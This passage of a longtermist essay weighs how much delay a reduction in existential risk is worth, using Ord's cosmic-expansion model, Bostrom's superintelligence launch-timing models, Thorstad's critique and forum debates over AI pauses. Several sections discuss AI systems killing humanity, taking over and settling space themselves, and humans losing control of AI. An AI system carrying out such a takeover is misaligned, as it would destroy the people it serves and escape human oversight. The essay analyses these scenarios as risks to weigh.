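Ord uses the example of a near-term existential risk of 20%, which someone manages to cut to 19%. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, so the expected value of the future grows by a factor of 81/80, or 1.25%. The longest delay worth accepting for this is

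T = ln(81/80)/D ≈ 0.0124/(1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million years

A one-point increase in the chance of a good future justifies a longer delay when that chance is low. Going from 50% to 51% is worth a delay of about 110 million years, and going from 10% to 11% is worth more than 500 million. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the expected value of the future, so it is worth waiting until half the galaxies we could have reached are out of reach, which takes about 3.8 billion years.

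The calculation treats an existential catastrophe as leaving nothing of value. Ord makes the same simplification and argues that it matters little. If a tenth of the value survived the catastrophe, the gain from preventing it would be a tenth smaller.

### Ten million years or fifty million?

Bostrom claimed in his 2003 paper that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord says the affectable universe will take 50 million years to shrink by 1%, or about 55 million if we don't round D up.

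The two figures are compatible, since Bostrom's is only a lower bound. He observed that galaxies last for billions of years, and presumably got his figure by taking 1% of one billion years, which is 10 million. He didn't derive it from the expansion of space, but it amounts to assuming a loss of one part in a billion a year, about 5.5 times D.

The units also differ, since Bostrom's 1% is a percentage point of probability and Ord's is a share of the reachable volume. Because p can't be more than 100%, a percentage point is always a relative gain of at least 1%, so at a loss rate of D it is worth at least 55 million years of delay. Bostrom's claim would hold even at a faster loss rate. If civilisation ran on starlight and every star went out 10 billion years from now, a year's delay would lose 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value, and a percentage point would still be worth about 19 million years.

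### What else the time could buy

A civilisation could also use the wait to build faster spacecraft or improve itself. Ord says that improving either the quality of what it achieves in each galaxy or its chance of reaching the launch date by one part in five billion would make up for a year's delay. An increase in spacecraft speed a third as large would also be enough.

If Q is the average value achieved per galaxy and f is the speed of the craft, the full condition is

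ln(1 + Δp/p) + ln(1 + ΔQ/Q) + 3 ln(1 + Δf/f) > DT

A delay of 10 million years loses 0.18% of the galaxies. The delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by 0.05%, quality by 0.05% and speed by 0.03%. Together these gains come to about 0.19%, because the gain in speed counts three times.

Proposals for very long delays rely on the quality term, Q. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* reports that Ord has argued for a "long reflection" before humanity takes on ambitious and irreversible projects, and that the philosopher William MacAskill suggested it might last a million years. Counting only the loss of galaxies, a reflection of that length would make up for the delay if it improved what humanity eventually does with them by one part in 5,500. It is much harder to say whether people would think better after a million years of discussion. Q could also fall,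 because a society that waited that long might settle on worse values than it started with.

### Danger during the wait

So far the wait itself has been safe. Let h be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that waiting adds. The chance of getting through T years is then exp(−hT), and the condition becomes

ln(1 + Δp/p) > (D + h)T

Here Δp is the gain from using the time well, before subtracting the dangers of waiting. h includes only the danger that a longer wait adds. For example, each extra century on a single planet adds another century's chance of a supervolcanic eruption that settlers elsewhere would survive. But if the danger comes from inventing a particular machine, postponing the invention delays the danger without adding to it.

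If the annual extinction risk h is one in a million, close to the upper bound on natural extinction risk inferred from the age of our genus, a relative gain of 1% is worth a delay of about 10,000 years. Without that risk, it would be worth a delay of 55 million years. A civilisation would lose about 30,000 galaxies over the 10,000 years, but that would be only 0.018% of the expected loss from waiting, with the rest coming from the risk of dying out before the delay ends.

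These break-even times are the longest waits a gain could justify. The best time to leave depends on how quickly the gains arrive. A civilisation should keep waiting as long as another year raises its chance of success by a larger proportion than D + h, and leave when the yearly gain drops below that.

Suppose the chance of success is 80% now and safety work could eventually raise it to 90%, with half of the remaining gain arriving every 20 years. The last column of the table gives the best time to leave.

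| Hazard during the wait (h) | Delay worth a 1% relative gain | D's share of the cost | Best wait in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 million years | 100% | 490 years |
| 1 in a million a year | 10,000 years | 0.018% | 240 years |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 years | 0.00018% | 105 years |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 10 years | 0.000018% | 40 years |

Even with no hazard, the best wait is under 500 years, because by then almost nothing is left to learn. Waiting millions of years would make sense only if safety improved extremely slowly the whole time.

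Cosmic expansion (D) accounts for most of the expected loss from delay only when the risk to humanity (h) is below 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or about one in 55 million a century. Hardly anyone thinks humanity is that safe today. In almost any real decision about delay, then, the loss of galaxies is negligible, and the decision depends on how much risk the delay removes and how much it adds.

### When three galaxies a year is a lot

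When the value of only one option grows with the size of the future, comparing shares doesn't work and the absolute loss matters. A government faces this kind of choice when it has to decide between bringing the first launch forward by a year and spending the same money on hospitals.

Ord points out that losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. At his lower count of stars, a year's delay puts about 180 billion of them out of reach. If an average star could sustain 10 billion biological humans, one of Bostrom's more cautious assumptions, that year's delay gives up room for about 1.8 × 10²¹ people at any one time, or more than 200 billion times the number alive today. Even if the chance of ever settling those stars were one in a million, the expected loss would still be room for about 200,000 times today's population.

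For someone who judges outcomes by the total number of lives, avoiding the loss from delayed cosmic expansion would outweigh nearly any benefit confined to Earth, provided that an earlier start actually meant that the ships left earlier.

### Whether sooner is better at all

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord asks more generally how a change made today could affect the total value of the future. He draws humanity's history as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces each year, so the area under it is the total value. Let v₀ be the value produced per year now, v₁ the value produced in the final year, v̄ the yearly average and τ the number of years humanity has left, so that the total is v̄τ.

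He then works out what happens when someone shifts or stretches the curve. An "advancement" shifts it Δt years earlier, and a "speed-up" compresses it so that humanity passes through every stage k times as fast. A "gain" raises the curve by a fixed amount Δv at every moment, and an "enhancement" multiplies its height by k.

| Change | Effect on total value |
|---|---|
| Advancement, with a fixed end date | (v₁ − v₀)Δt |
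| Advancement, with an end date that moves too | −v₀Δt |
| Speed-up, with a fixed end date | (v₁ − v̄)(1 − 1/k)τ |
| Speed-up, with an end date that moves too | −v̄(1 − 1/k)τ |
| Gain | τΔv |
| Enhancement | (k − 1)v̄τ |
| Chance of surviving near-term risk multiplied by k | (k − 1)v̄τ |

The first two rows matter most for delay. If progress jumps ahead by a year, humanity skips a year at today's level. If the end date is fixed, for instance by the death of the last stars, humanity gets an extra year at the final level in exchange. But if humanity is heading for an invention that destroys it, advancing all progress by a year also brings the end forward by a year, and nothing replaces the skipped year.

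Ord makes this point in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought. He compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner, but hears one song fewer. He says economists have missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue for ever, so there is always more of the curve to bring forward. He argues that the case for hurrying progress depends on what will eventually end humanity, which histories of progress rarely discuss, but he doesn't conclude that progress is bad. A civilisation could also advance some kinds of progress and hold back others, which changes the shape of the curve and can be worth much more than moving the whole curve earlier.

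Reducing existential risk becomes more valuable the longer humanity will last, but advancing progress does not, even with a fixed end date. If humanity spends most of its time on a high plateau, moving everything forward by a year adds about 1/τ of the total value, where τ is the number of years left. With a million years left, that is as good as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the safety improvement would be much easier to achieve, since advancing all progress by a year might take as much effort as everybody alive puts in over a year.

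Delaying departure shifts the curve later and permanently lowers it, because fewer galaxies remain to settle. In Ord's terms, it combines a negative advancement with the opposite of an enhancement. On the long-plateau assumption, each year of delay loses a share of about 1/τ through the shift and D through the lost galaxies, so the lost galaxies matter more if humanity has over 5.5 billion years left.

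This also gives a reason to hurry that holds despite Ord's worry about the end date. Suppose humanity will destroy itself a fixed time after it sets out. Setting out a year earlier loses one year at today's level, v₀, but increases the value of everything that follows by a share D. Leaving earlier is better if the future is worth more than 5.5 billion years at today's level, which a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would easily exceed. But if that civilisation destroyed itself before reaching the furthest galaxies, D would overstate the gain from leaving earlier.

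### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that reducing existential risk is worth as much as Bostrom and Ord believe. In *High risk, low reward* he starts with Ord's model, in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, that is only four centuries' worth.

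If this century's risk falls by a tenth and later risks stay the same, the gain is 0.1v, whatever r is. When r is higher, a tenth of it is a bigger cut, but the future this saves is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. A project that removed a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad says that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

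He then tries assumptions more favorable to reducing risk. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 5 million centuries at today's value when the risk is 0.02% a century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. If value doesn't grow, lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every century is worth five ninths of a century.

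A reduction in risk can be worth a long delay if humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level and stays there. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a delay of 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity probably won't reach safety anyway.

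Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall too vague or too weak. People might become wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would cut risk by the enormous factor required. Uniting the world's large countries would give each of them at most about 20 times as many people to protect. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on the environment, but in his model risk rises with consumption, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one towards it.

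The break-even condition still holds. In the simple model with a 20% risk, a 10% cut raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. If we count only lost galaxies, that gain would justify a delay of about 136 million years. But a 20% risk per century also means a 0.22% risk per year during the delay, which reduces the acceptable delay to about 11 years. The objection matters most when we compare the future with present goods, because a future worth four centuries no longer outweighs everything else.

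One reader of *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about the argument, objected to treating even a 0.01% risk per century as very low. At that rate humanity has essentially no chance of lasting 10 billion years, which the reader found absurd. Finding this absurd doesn't show that humanity will last that long, but even a small chance of lasting safety has a large effect on the result, as it did in Tarsney's model. A 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries would by itself make the 10% cut worth about 160 centuries, ten times the figure for a certain fall to 0.1%. Thorstad's doubts about particular routes to safety don't seem strong enough to rule out a 1% chance.

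### Would anyone really wait ten million years?

On the EA Forum, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024) asked for objections to a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the group, replied that he wouldn't delay AI by five years to cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but might to cut it by 10 points. Two supporters of a pause answered that they expected a reduction of around 10 points or more.

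The smaller gain would be worth more than 10,000 times what the delay would lose, by the break-even condition. When another participant quoted Bostrom's ten million years, Barnett asked how many people believed the claim literally. He thought even people who care only about the long term should use a "pragmatic" discount rate above zero, because predictions about the more distant future are less reliable.

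Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that any fixed rate leads to absurd conclusions over long enough periods. In his example, the rate is about 0.47% a year, so a civilisation 10,000 years from now is worth roughly 2 × 10⁻²¹ as much as one today. At that rate, our distant ancestors should have preferred a slightly better meal to the existence of our whole civilisation. David Manheim, another participant, calls this "candy bar extinction", because at any fixed rate a candy bar now is worth more than preventing an otherwise certain extinction far enough in the future.

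Barnett conceded that a fixed discount rate might be wrong. He suggested a rate that depends on how much change people expect, rising in the years before very advanced AI and falling again once technology matures. Habryka said he would suggest roughly the same thing to anyone who wanted to keep a discount rate.

Barnett denies that we can know what a pause would do to the far future, while Habryka denies that value falls by the same share every year, so the remaining disagreement isn't really about the value of future people. Bostrom's claim assumes a percentage-point reduction in risk. If that reduction is real, uncertainty about the far future has already gone into estimating it, and discounting the result again for unpredictability would count the same doubt twice. But Barnett can fairly reply that nobody should trust such an estimate.

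A very low discount rate is also enough to reject the literal pause. For a rise from 80% to 81%, a rate of 1.1 parts in a billion a year is enough to make ten million years too long. Habryka's example is not an objection to a rate that low, since our ancestors would have given us 99.999% of full weight. Manheim's still is, because the weight would fall to about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ by year 60 billion.

Even without discounting, a hazard of the same size would rule out the pause, because at one in a million a year humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the ten million years. Bostrom's figure is best read as an estimate of how much delay the reduction in risk would be worth, rather than as a choice anyone expects to face.

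In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) raises a different objection. He accepts Bostrom's reasoning for an asteroid that would leave Earth lifeless, but argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity might settle space themselves, so the loss would fall mainly on the people alive at the time. He would accept a year's delay for a 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction, but not a decade's delay for a one-point cut, largely because of what people now alive would lose from the delay.

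David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, replied that this argument works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. If an AI civilisation did even slightly less good with the galaxies than humans would, the difference would be astronomical. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, so humans would stay in charge a little longer but the long run would be the same. Denkenberger said the stakes would remain astronomical even if humans were 99.9999999% likely to lose control eventually.

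How much delay a reduction in takeover risk justifies depends on how likely humans are to lose control later anyway. Suppose a future run by AI would be worth half as much as one run by humans, and some policy cuts the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. If humans are 99% likely to lose control later, the policy raises the expected value of the future by about one part in 10,000, which is enough to offset the galaxies lost in more than 500,000 years of delay. At Denkenberger's figure of 99.9999999%, it offsets about 20 days. That gain would still be enormous in absolute terms, but so would the loss from a decade of delay.

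## What changes if people alive today count for more?

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people, not because of how many worthwhile lives come to exist. Losing a distant galaxy then hardly matters, because the people who might have lived there will never exist to be harmed by the loss. Delay still matters, because some of the people alive today will die before the benefits arrive.

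### Deaths instead of galaxies

INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures from the French institute for population studies, gives a world population of 8.3 billion and 7.7 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, or about 64 million deaths a year. If people died at the expansion loss rate D, only one or two would die each year. The actual death rate, 0.77%, is about 42 million times D, so the lost galaxies add practically nothing to the harm done by waiting.

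The death rate among people alive now will also rise as they age. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that a crude death rate like this one is not adjusted for age, so an older population has a higher rate even if the risk of dying at each age is the same. In about 120 years practically everyone alive today will be dead, so a ten-million-year delay would not benefit them, however safe it made the future.

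Someone who adds up lives might reply that births replace the dead, since INED's table shows about two births for every death. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of impatience, distinguishes the risk of dying from the risk of human extinction. Both give people a reason to enjoy things sooner, but people can partly offset the risk of dying by having children. On a strict person-affecting view, children don't offset that risk at all, because a newborn doesn't compensate the person who died.

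### Speed against safety

Bostrom recognized in 2003 that his argument for putting safety above almost everything else would not persuade someone with a person-affecting view. Such a person has to weigh speed against safety, and the result depends on whether people alive today could live to see space settled.

If people alive today can't live beyond a normal lifespan, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of them. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several. If medicine might halt ageing in time, they have much more to lose, because they could live enormously long lives with far greater mental powers. They would miss that chance if a global catastrophe killed them or if they died of old age before the medicine arrived.

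Bostrom didn't claim that such a breakthrough was likely. He thought technological forecasts had too poor a record for anyone to put its probability below about 1%, and that 1% of an astronomical benefit could still be astronomical. But the benefit is only that large if extra years of life keep their value. If a person's second thousand years would add very little to the first, a 1% chance of living for a billion years is not worth much more than a 1% chance of living for a thousand.

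### A dangerous operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) presents a set of models of the trade-off. He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the launch might kill everyone but might also bring medicine that stops ageing. He compares launching to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

The models count only people who already exist. Bostrom deliberately sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. His 2003 conclusion that safety should come first depended on that view, so the new paper doesn't retract it.

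In the simplest model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, their yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

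Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the launch safer. Let P be the risk at present and s the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. During another year of waiting, a share m₀ of people die and lose their chance, 1 − P, of a very long life. In return, the risk to everyone else falls by about sP, and people live one more ordinary year, which is worth a share m₁ of a very long life. The best time to launch is when the two sides balance:

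m₀(1 − P) = sP + m₁

The rule resembles the one for when a civilisation should set out into space, except that human mortality replaces D and the hazard of waiting. Solving it for P gives the risk at which to launch, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%.

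The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting and with a pure time preference of 3% a year.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut in that risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
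| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

Without discounting, the waits are short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The waits are long only when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

These results are sensitive to the death rate. A constant 2.5% matches the average number of years people have left, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. It implies that 1.8 billion of today's people will die within ten years, whereas the United Nations rate of 0.77% implies a little over 600 million. If Bostrom's formula uses 0.77%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because the death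 rate of an ageing group rises. So even someone who cares only about people alive today may have reason to wait a decade.

Mortality also differs from D in that people can reduce it. Bostrom's example is a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, without superintelligence. Fifty years of extra safety work would then harm people less than ten years of waiting does now. A reader of the paper on LessWrong complained that Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could considerably delay the best launch date but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make more time for safety, but that it has been slow so far.

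### Discounting later years of life

In Bostrom's basic model, pure time preference makes people wait longer, although it usually makes delay look worse by shrinking the value of a future that starts late. This is because a failed launch kills people immediately, while the reward for a successful one is spread over centuries. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. The long life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If the only options are to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

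A higher discount rate can shorten the best wait before launching superintelligence if the launch also makes life better, because people who discount the future want the improvement soon. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years when life after the launch is no better than now, but shortens it from 7.7 to 6.7 years when life becomes twice as good.

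Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life less the more years they already expect to have. These people are more cautious. If the discount rate is 3%, life is twice as good after the launch, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, they would wait 4.4 years, while people without this preference would launch at once.

### Fast, then a short pause

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks this work will speed up sharply once a finished system exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once the easiest problems are solved.

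In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause before launching is about nine months. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

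Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not treat it as a policy recommendation, because nobody controls the timing that precisely and a badly designed pause could do harm. For example, development might move to less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If computers kept improving during a pause, AI could also advance dangerously fast afterward.

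### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision to consider only people who already exist. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, even if they are only exploring one moral view, and especially if the work they postpone might come too late. He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as a guide.

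Bostrom warns in his preface that he has left out other important factors, and he told LessWrong readers that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view on its own. He thinks its implications are worth knowing because it may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy, but the surgery comparison fits only the person-affecting view, because a failed launch, unlike a failed operation, would also prevent all later generations from existing.

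Häggström also points out that people care about more than their own well-being. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, who commented on the paper, notes that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom considers families, but suggests that the effects may roughly cancel out, since old people want more time for their grandchildren and young people want their grandparents saved. This doesn't cover many living people's wish for humanity to continue, which a person-affecting view could count as one of their interests.

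A patient also agrees to surgery, but most of humanity would have no say in the launch. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population first, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that someone can work out the trade-offs to inform a decision without settling who should make it.

Another reader noticed that Bostrom's simplest model gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live to 1,400 in both cases. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, yet that plan would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that 97% is the risk below which life expectancy rises, not a risk he considers acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a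 way that allowing technology to progress is not. The example still shows that the model counts human extinction only as 8.3 billion deaths.

### If machines inherit the galaxies

Barnett reaches a similar position without restricting moral concern to people alive today. His first reason is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Even with plenty of data, researchers still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. So he would judge AI policy mainly by its effects in the coming decades, as people do with wars and medical treatments.

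But the long-term effects of extinction seem easier to predict than those of most events. Someone who can't say what a country will be like in 500 years can still say that it won't exist if all its people are dead. Charlie Guthmann, in a reply on the EA Forum, objected that Barnett treats the long-term harms as unknowable but the medical benefits as nearly certain. Guthmann says new drugs take at least seven years to win approval even when the underlying science already exists, so AI that arrived in 2030 might not do much for patients until the early 2040s.

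Barnett's second reason is that AI systems might kill everyone and then settle space, which he calls a "catastrophe of replacement". He sees no reason why only biological brains should produce moral value, so he rejects the idea that such a civilisation would be worthless because machines can't be conscious.

He therefore weighs the deaths a catastrophe would cause against the deaths AI could prevent, so he would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay. At today's death rate, the number would be about 640 million, and AI could not have prevented all of those deaths.

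Critics doubt that whatever replaced humanity would do as well. Dylan Richardson, another forum member, thinks AI minds could be far stranger than Barnett supposes, perhaps with only brief flashes of experience that begin and end with a task. They might never build a civilisation, or might suffer most of the time. Toby Tremlett warns that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone while machines still depended on people. The power stations would then fail and the AI would stop running, so no machines would be left to settle space.

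Barnett's strongest reply remains that humans may lose control later anyway. He also doubts that pausing would make AI much safer. He thinks aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found. But after a fatal aeroplane crash, engineers are still alive to fix the fault. The same process works less well for a technology whose first serious failure might kill everyone.

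### The same ten years on both views

Barnett's second trade, a ten-year delay for a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, shows how far the views differ. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that waiting ten years reduces it to 19%. A successful launch gives everyone alive then a life expectancy of 1,400 years and starts the settlement of space, so waiting also delays settlement by ten years. A failed launch leaves nothing of value.

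| | Every possible future life counts | Only people alive today count |
|---|---|---|
| What the delay loses | galaxies, at 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year | people, at 0.77% a year |
| Share lost in ten years | 0.00000018% | 7.4% |
| Relative gain in the chance of success | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Better choice | wait | launch now |
| Smallest cut in risk worth ten years | 0.00000015 percentage points | about 6 percentage points |

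If the launch happens now, 80% of today's 8.3 billion people, or 6.64 billion, can expect to get the long life. If it happens in ten years, about 7.69 billion of them will still be alive, and 81% of those is 6.22 billion. Waiting for the safer launch therefore means that over 400 million fewer people get the long life. Waiting would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to about 14% or less. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, only 6.46 billion would survive the wait, so fewer people would get the long life than if the launch happened now, even if waiting removed all the risk.

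On the impersonal view, the gain is nearly seven million times the loss of galaxies. A ten-year wait is therefore worth it on that view, but not on the person-affecting one, if it cuts the risk by between a tiny fraction of a percentage point and about six points. Barnett's other trade, a one-year wait that cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, falls outside this range. It raises the number of people who get the long life from 6.64 billion to 7.41 billion, so the wait is worth it on both views.

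The disagreement over a ten-year delay depends on life extension. Suppose superintelligence did nothing for people's health, and everyone had 40 years left with or without it. If the death rate is constant, as Bostrom assumes, launching now would reduce life expectancy to 32 years, and launching in ten years would reduce it to about 34. Both views would then favour waiting.

If AI would settle the galaxies anyway, waiting gains less on the impersonal view. But losing ten years of expansion matters so little that waiting is still better unless the AI civilisation would be worth at least 99.99998% as much as the human one, or humans would almost certainly lose control later. If the AI civilisation would be worth more than the human one, both views favour launching now.

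Giving people alive today some extra weight does not change the impersonal answer. By the life-expectancy calculation, the ten-year wait loses them about 5 × 10¹¹ years of life. Suppose the reachable galaxies could support 10³¹ people at a time, with 10²¹ stars and ten billion people around each. Even if such a civilisation lasted only 1,000 years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would add 10³² expected years of life. The wait would then be worthwhile if a year of a future person's life counted for more than 5 × 10⁻²¹ times as much as a year of life today, so someone could care a billion times more about people alive now and still choose to wait.

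The person-affecting answer therefore requires either giving possible future people almost no weight or refusing to add the two kinds of value together. Bostrom suggests something like the second, a "moral parliament" in which groups represent different moral views. Each group could have a fixed share of influence, however many lives it cares about. If each group judged the wait by the percentage it gained or lost, the impersonal view would gain 1.25% and the person-affecting view would lose about 5% of life expectancy. The impersonal view would then need roughly four fifths of the influence for the parliament to choose to wait.

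People could also compromise between the two answers. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would accept a life expectancy of 1,008 years instead of 1,120. They would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%.
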